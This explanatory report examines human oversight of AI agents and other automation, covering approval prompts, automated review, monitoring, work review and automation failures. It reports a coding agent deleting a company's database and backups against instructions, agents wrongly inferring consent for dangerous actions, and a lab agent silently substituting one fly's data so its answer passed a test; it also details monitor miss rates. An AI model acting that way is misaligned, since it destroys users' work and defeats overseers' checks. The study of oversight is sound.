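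To have a skill of 1 left at the fourth decision, after three periods of loss, they must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

Their skill then falls from 1.372 to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1, just as the new training begins to help. In general, if people keep a share q of their skill each period and training takes L periods, the starting reserve must equal the required skill divided by q^(L−1). The reserve can be smaller if some training is already under way, help arrives sooner, or checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice.

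### Legal minimums for practice

Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the rule for nuclear reactor operators in the United States, who must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

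An American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. But these give little practice in diagnosing instrument failures or navigating without the computer, the skills that Casner's pilots had most trouble with. The European Union also requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, according to Ong and colleagues.

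In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who use automation stay proficient in manual flight, and could not easily find out how often they fly by hand. The reactor rules are stronger because they require both a minimum amount of practice and regular tests of whether people can still do the job.

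### When a skill can go

Keeping up an unneeded skill wastes time and money. Few people can still extract a square root by hand, and this does no harm because somebody whose calculator breaks can use another one. Many skills that AI agents make redundant may be similar. However, an organisation can let a skill fade only if it doesn't count on anybody as the fallback. In Gan and Gan's model, the human reserve can be small or even zero if a second automated check is good enough, the decision can safely wait, the organisation can suspend the service, or outside experts can arrive in time.

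People can be a fallback even when no one calls them that. A developer who approves an agent's changes, for example, is expected to catch errors that the automated tests miss, and needs enough skill to recognise them even when every system is working.

If a company's billing agent breaks down and the invoices can wait for the supplier to fix it, the company's engineers don't need to be able to repair the billing software. But if the invoices have to go out that night and the emergency plan names two engineers, those two need to have worked on the software recently without the agent's help.

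## How people oversee AI agents in practice

Engineers who stay in practice can step in when an agent breaks down, but somebody also has to oversee the agent while it works. That person can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check the finished work. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software development accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's API in early 2026. Code is unusually easy to test, compare and review before release, so oversight may work less well in fields where checking work takes as much expertise as doing it.

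### Approving each action

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. When it asks, the user sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it. The agent waits for an answer, but clicking "approve" is the quickest way to get it moving again, so a distracted user can easily let a dangerous command through.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is more informative because it suggests that they give plans more thought.

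Users also have more to disagree with in a plan than in the individual actions that carry it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who wants billing software fixed probably has a view on how it should treat refunds, but not on which command the agent uses to search the files. Each user message also led to about ten actions on average, so a user who had to approve every action would answer about ten prompts per message.

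By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point either switched off all approval prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

To measure how well people review approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through the session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

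Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The decline looks like the one Mackworth found in people watching his clock, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

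The 13.6% catch rate probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and they may have assumed that damage to a test environment didn't matter. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, whereas participants in the 1993 flight-task experiment knew they had to catch the automation's misses. But dangerous commands are probably rarer in real work, which would make people more likely to miss them. The study gives good evidence that people click through prompts when nothing seems to be at stake, but its exact catch rate may not apply elsewhere.

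Organisations often have a person review what an automated check lets through. Here that would have added very little. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them, so using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been independent of the check's. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

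### Handing approval to an automated check

A catch rate of 89% means little without the false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives figures for an earlier version and explains how it worked. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. The second model reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

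In the review, a fast first pass errs towards blocking actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Anthropic tested both passes on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

| | Safe actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
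| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try once more without needing human attention, which is a large advantage over an alarm that interrupts a person.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Asking users would be most useful in these cases, because they can say what they meant better than any check can. But the model had already mistaken something else for consent, so nothing triggered a question.

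Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model graded each one for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different things. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the monitoring flagged more harmless sessions under automated review, the percentage for that group would be lower even if serious harm was equally common.

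On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes automated review as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in one popular code editor on every plan. It suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. No mode automatically approves certain actions, such as deleting critical folders, unless the user has turned that safeguard off.

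Other companies are making similar changes. Cursor, which also makes a coding agent, has an automated review that blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats that use this review.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, even though people in the tester study let through 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people review a few important changes much more carefully than they review dozens of routine prompts. That is plausible, and the rejection rate for plans gives it some support, but the tester study did not examine it. A company that follows the advice by sending an engineer 50 production prompts a day may get no more protection than the testers provided.

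### Watching and interrupting

A user who lets the agent run without approval is on the loop. They can see a running log of its actions, and often its current plan, and they have to decide whether to stop it. Before Anthropic introduced automated review, its February 2026 study measured how often people work this way. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

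More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds, although the longest turns lasted over 45 minutes.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when it matters. That would be a better use of their attention. But the same figures could reflect growing complacency. Someone who is asked to approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Without those prompts, interruptions should become more common even if the person is paying less attention. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks.

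In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and 17% of the time because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some stopped it because they already had what they needed. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, those users stop the agent to inform or correct it in about 3% of turns. The study did not measure how many turns go wrong, so we can't tell whether that is enough.

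Interventions can also become rarer because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The figures may not show how any one person changes with experience. The study covered people who had signed up since late September, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to let the agent run from the beginning.

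Each interpretation is probably right for some errors. An experienced user may quickly notice an agent repeating a failed command or editing the wrong file. But if the agent misunderstands a requirement and then works smoothly, nothing in the log stands out, so the user has little reason to interrupt.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time. When they did, they mostly skimmed, or noticed indirect signs of trouble such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so they could reasonably check only the result, but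 this becomes riskier with agents that run for hours.

Agents also do so much work that it is hard to monitor. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

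*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, describes how scientists at a computational biology laboratory test agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent has to work out from video when each leg of a fruit fly is on the ground and when it is moving. The lead researcher checks the result with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't, he can see at a glance that something has gone wrong, without following the agent's steps.

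But the plot does not reveal every error. One of the two programming languages numbers the first video frame 0, and the other numbers it 1. An agent that overlooks this when passing data between them shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks right, but the labels no longer match the fly's movements.

### When the agent asks

Unlike an autopilot, an agent can also stop and ask what the user wants. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is helpful because people are less involved in difficult work. Across all agents using its programming interface, Anthropic estimated that a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

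Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Answering a specific question when the answer matters is much easier for the user than watching for something to go wrong. But the agent also frames the choice, and in Anthropic's coin-flip trial, analysts usually sided with the option the agent favoured.

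An agent can ask only about what it recognises as uncertain. If it confidently misreads the request, it will carry on without asking, and a user who expects questions may assume that all is well, which would be an omission error. The study counted how often the agent stopped but could not determine whether it stopped at the right moments.

### Checking the finished work

Most of the oversight the 17 developers described happened after the agent had finished. The reviewer usually has the changed code, the agent's summary and some test results, and must decide whether to accept the work, correct it or send it back. There is usually no rush, and the difficulty is finding a silent error in work that looks complete.

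In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. An agent wrote the code. In each round, one solution was correct, one visibly failed the built-in tests, and one passed them but contained an error. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

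Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in wrong solutions as in correct ones.

One task was to write billing code that kept a running total of a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose the error. Entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The researchers tracked how close participants came to running such a check.

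| Step | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the error | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it (including two cases by another route) | 10 | 18 |

Participants nearly always checked something, but many of the checks had no particular connection to what might be wrong. This was the most common point of failure. In five cases, participants produced output that revealed the error but did not realise what it meant. Similarly, people in Manzey's experiments opened the right readings and still accepted wrong advice.

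In the flight-task experiments, the main problem was that other work drew attention away from the gauges. The programmers missed most of the silent errors even though they could concentrate on one piece of code at a time. A pointer out of position is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, but to notice that a program ignores refunds, a reviewer has to think of refunds. More time or fewer distractions will help only if the reviewer knows what to test.

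Programming skill did help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although the advanced group had only seven people and the beginner group six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Using agents often does not seem to teach people how to check them, so heavy use is a poor reason for an organisation to treat someone as a qualified reviewer.

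A reviewer's activity would also be a poor guide to the quality of the review. Participants spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 6 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they succeeded, they spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Unlike in the search-feed experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, eye movements did not reliably distinguish success from failure, so looking at the right lines of code is evidently not enough to understand them.

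### After a failure

Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. Feedback had the opposite effect in the search tasks, where it rarely revealed a mistake, whereas here it exposed errors that people had missed. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, and some to suspicion, since one participant concluded that the tasks contained traps. Developers don't get this feedback if their agent's silent errors are never discovered.

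Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, and the group with a task in between had only six people. It would also be surprising if a single success undid the effect of a failure, because varying reliability kept people alert for whole sessions in the 1993 experiment. Across the whole study, participants fixed about 40% of the silent errors, whether these came before or after the visible failure.

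The 39% catch rate is also specific to this experiment. It ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task. A third of the agent's solutions contained a silent error, which is probably far more than a developer would see at work. That high error rate should have kept people alert, but some participants put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

### What reviewers rely on

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had similar habits in their real work. Some read every line of an agent's code, especially when it had to fit into a large existing system. But many took shortcuts because there was so much code and they had to review it again after each correction. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when it used a tool or language they didn't know. One developer had deployed a feature written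 in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

All of these can be reasonable. Tests are a good substitute for reading the code if they cover what matters, so a few developers focus on reviewing the tests. Trusting the agent in areas the reviewer doesn't know well is harder to defend, because the reviewer is least able to spot mistakes there. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different errors, and agents trained on similar material may make many of the same ones.

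Developers also judged the finished work by the plan they had approved, assuming that the agent had followed it. Users' willingness to reject plans is therefore less reassuring, because even a careful user can approve a good plan and receive work that doesn't follow it.

Passi and Singh saw this happen in the fruit fly laboratory. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

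Reviewing an agent's steps like this can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Asking for a more informative output can save much of this effort. If the fly researchers had asked for each fly's average along with the final figure, they could have seen at once that every fly had the same average.

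## When removing the human made systems safer, and when it did not

Reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, and reviewing its work properly can take a long time. An organisation could instead let the agent act without human approval or monitoring. Machines that act without waiting for a person have prevented deaths in fighter jets, on railways and on city streets. Automation has also contributed to two airliner crashes and brought a trading firm close to collapse in under an hour.

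### When a person has no time to act

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Some pilots lose track of which way is up, and others pass out when a hard turn drains the blood from their heads. Many F-16s now carry a system that takes over in these cases. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. If it predicts a crash, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs steeply and gives control back.

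On one training flight, a student passed out in a turn, and the jet fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, saw this and radioed "recover," but the student could not respond. The system pulled the jet up with less than four seconds left.

The Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system must, in order of priority, do no harm, avoid interfering, and prevent collisions. It therefore acts only when a crash is imminent, so pilots can still fly low on purpose. In tests that ended in 2010, it took control 1,670 times without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Pilots can override it, according to Defence Blog. The Air Force automated only the last few seconds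 before a crash, when the pilot may be unable to act, and left the rest of the flying to the pilot.

Airliners have a similar system for avoiding each other. When two are about to collide, their computers coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, working alone at two workstations, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, and the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

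The system's advice would have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller did not know what the system had advised, and German investigators found that the rules on whether to follow the system or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that pilots must follow the system even when a controller tells them otherwise. This rule took away the pilots' discretion, but they usually still fly the manoeuvre themselves.

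### When the system can stop itself

Driverless trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s, when lines opened in Kobe, Japan, and Lille, France. They run on closed tracks with signalling that keeps them apart, and many lines have platform doors that keep people off the rails. If something goes wrong, a train can usually stop and wait for staff.

Even so, some failures have surprised the operators. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the system did not check that it had arrived. People can make the same mistake. On a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an employee driving an empty train by hand set off in the wrong direction and hit a full one, injuring more than 200 people. It is hard to say how much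 safety comes from removing the driver, because driverless lines tend to be newer and are more likely to have platform doors.

Driving on public streets is a much less restricted task. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the taxis' crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
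|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. Waymo takes the human rates from police reports and traffic estimates for ordinary vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

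The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 90% fewer injury claims than for the newest human-driven cars and 92% fewer than for human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

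The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. It read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

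The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate. Little of it applies to other companies, which do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage data by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, but this method cannot show which group crashes more often.

The comparison also leaves out the same car with a person ready to take over, which is the arrangement that matters most for oversight. An attentive person might prevent some of the remaining crashes, or might cause others by grabbing the wheel. The person may also be looking at a phone, as in the Uber crash in Tempe.

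### People who answer questions

Waymo's cars can still get help from people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. When a car's software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends them a question, and they might reply by suggesting a path around an obstacle. They do not watch or drive the cars. The car remains in control and can reject the advice. Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. A car that loses its connection can find a place to pull over by itself.

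Like users who answer an agent's questions, the staff don't have to watch for trouble, but they can help only when the software requests it, and they can be wrong. They are not on the loop, because nobody is watching the car, or in the loop, because the car doesn't normally need their approval.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus picking up children. The car's software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop signs out, and the car drove past it. Nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had been safe until it acted on the worker's answer. But the software was also unreliable around school buses, and a month earlier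 Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars to update it after similar incidents.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, notes that all seven companies it questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The companies also refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars' safety depends on those workers.

Seventy people can serve 3,000 cars only if few cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived together that some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Philip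 Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars. A company whose AI agents refer difficult cases to a few employees could have the same problem if a shared service breaks and every agent requests help at once.

### Automation with nothing to stop it

In the summer of 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. When trading began on 1 August, that server ran old code that kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the firm's system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

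People were present throughout. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Nobody could have approved 4 million orders one by one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission faulted Knight for lacking controls that would have stopped its orders once they exceeded a set financial limit.

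Pilots on the Boeing 737 MAX could intervene, but Boeing had not prepared them to. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions and relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

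Before the first crash, Boeing did not tell pilots that the software existed. It assumed they would recognise the symptoms and respond correctly within seconds, but the false reading also set off several other alarms. By the second crash, pilots knew about the software. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor it was using, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct the nose by hand.

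The F-16 system also moves the aircraft without the pilot's approval, but its designers ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions and tested it by having it take over many times. Boeing's software acted on a single sensor without checking it against another. The repaired version compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and cannot push harder than the pilots can pull.

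A more recent failure, which Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates to 24 April 2026, involved an AI agent at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. The company was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent found that its login details did not match and tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Chandler's (2026) *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked.

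One command from an AI coding agent deleted a startup's live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume, and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Most of the details come from the founder, Jeremy Crane, who blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation, and the agent had access to credentials that worked far beyond the test environment, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

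Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. An approval prompt might also have prevented the loss, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when prompted. A delay protects the data even if the user approves the deletion by mistake, as long as someone notices within two days.

### What a person can add

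On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's job was only to report, and others would have had to order a counter-attack, so we don't know that a different report would have led to war.

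Petrov and the Tupolev's crew both went against an automatic warning, but only Petrov had good independent evidence. He knew what an attack should look like, which the satellite system did not take into account. The Tupolev's crew had an instruction from a controller who had less information than the system, and who told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The consequences of a mistake also differed. Petrov could wait for radar, and a counter-attack could not be taken back, whereas for the Tupolev's crew it was dangerous to hesitate.

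Airlines also rely on people by having two pilots in the cockpit. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, for perhaps two hours or more, while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as today's arrangement. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that in some situations it could not be shown to be as safe.

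Illness in the pilot flying can be hard to detect. In a simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice it, and the sensors that Rutten and colleagues reviewed were less dependable. A pilot who has just woken up may also think poorly for up to 35 minutes. A lone pilot has nobody to check a decision. In one simulator scenario, the pilot flying chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only when the second pilot returned to the cockpit.

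A second pilot can catch the other pilot's errors and take over if the other collapses, even though Mosier and Skitka found that two pilots were no better than one at catching the automation's errors. Similarly, a second employee who reviews an agent's work may notice that the first gave it the wrong instructions.

The study did not show that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well some of the planned systems would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. EASA now wants cockpits with better automation and crew monitoring to be proven with two pilots before it considers fewer. This is a cautious way to remove a person, since the new system builds up a record while the second pilot is still there.

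### When people and AI decide together

Accidents and near misses are unusual, but experiments can show how people and AI perform together on ordinary tasks. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations did worse than the better partner on decisions and better on creating content. They tended to beat both partners when the human was the better one, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way.

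Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from these experiments. Comparing against the better of the two is also slightly too strict, because the higher scorer in an experiment may owe some of its lead to luck.

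A simple model shows why adding a person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI makes errors in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also spoils a share *f* of the correct answers by overruling them. The reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, the reviewer improves overall accuracy only by making fewer than 2.1% of the correct answers wrong. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the limit falls to 0.4%. A reviewer who once helped can therefore do harm with the same skill after the AI improves. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A reviewer who makes many small mistakes may still be worth having if they prevent a few disasters, but the pooled experiments mostly cannot detect this because they measure average performance.

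Other studies suggest how humans and AI can work together better. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) found that humans and AI together beat either alone in three of seven sets of medical results. In the other four, the AI was better than the humans, who did not correct enough of its errors. In a re-analysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found tentative signs that combinations did better when people learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't.

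Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though they caution that the studies with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways. The finding fits the F-16, where the pilot flies and the computer takes over in the last few seconds before the plane would hit the ground.

### Conditions for leaving the person out

The successes and failures differ less in how much the machine did than in what happened when something went wrong.

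| Case | Task | What was known about failures | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 system | Avoid hitting the ground | Many automatic recoveries in tests | Climb, then return control |
| Driverless metro | Run trains on closed track | Decades of operation | Stop |
| Waymo | Drive in chosen areas | Long testing with people at the wheel | Usually, stop or pull over |
| Knight Capital | Send stock orders | Nobody caught the faulty installation | Stop trading, but nothing triggered it |
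| 737 MAX software | Push the nose down in set conditions | Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond | Stop pushing, but it kept going |
| PocketOS's agent | Open-ended software work | Too many possible failures to test | Stop and ask, but it did not |

A narrow task helps, because designers can list and test more of what might go wrong, but it is not enough. Knight's and Boeing's software also had narrow tasks. Knight had failed to anticipate a server missing an update, and Boeing a broken sensor. Both were ordinary faults, and neither system stopped itself when they occurred.

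The safe state a system falls back on also has to be safe in the circumstances. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision, and the car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a crash, dragging her about 20 feet. An AI agent that stops halfway through a data transfer might likewise do more harm than if it had finished.

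The three successes relied on testing because a crash can't be undone. Most AI agents do work too varied to test this way, so being able to undo their actions matters much more. A company can discard an agent's bad changes to a copy of its billing software, but if the agent can send payments, the company needs to limit their size or delay them.

Speed differs from the other conditions because it can rule out a person as the fallback without making the machine safe. Knight's orders, for example, were also too fast for people. When a system is too fast to oversee, has no safe state, and fails in poorly understood ways, the remaining options are to slow it down or not use it, as Bainbridge argued for nuclear plants.

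These conditions come from the same few cases they are meant to explain, and people remember those cases because they ended in disaster or a narrow escape. If the missiles had been real, Petrov would be an example of a man who ignored a warning. Waymo's record is better evidence because it includes the miles driven without incident.

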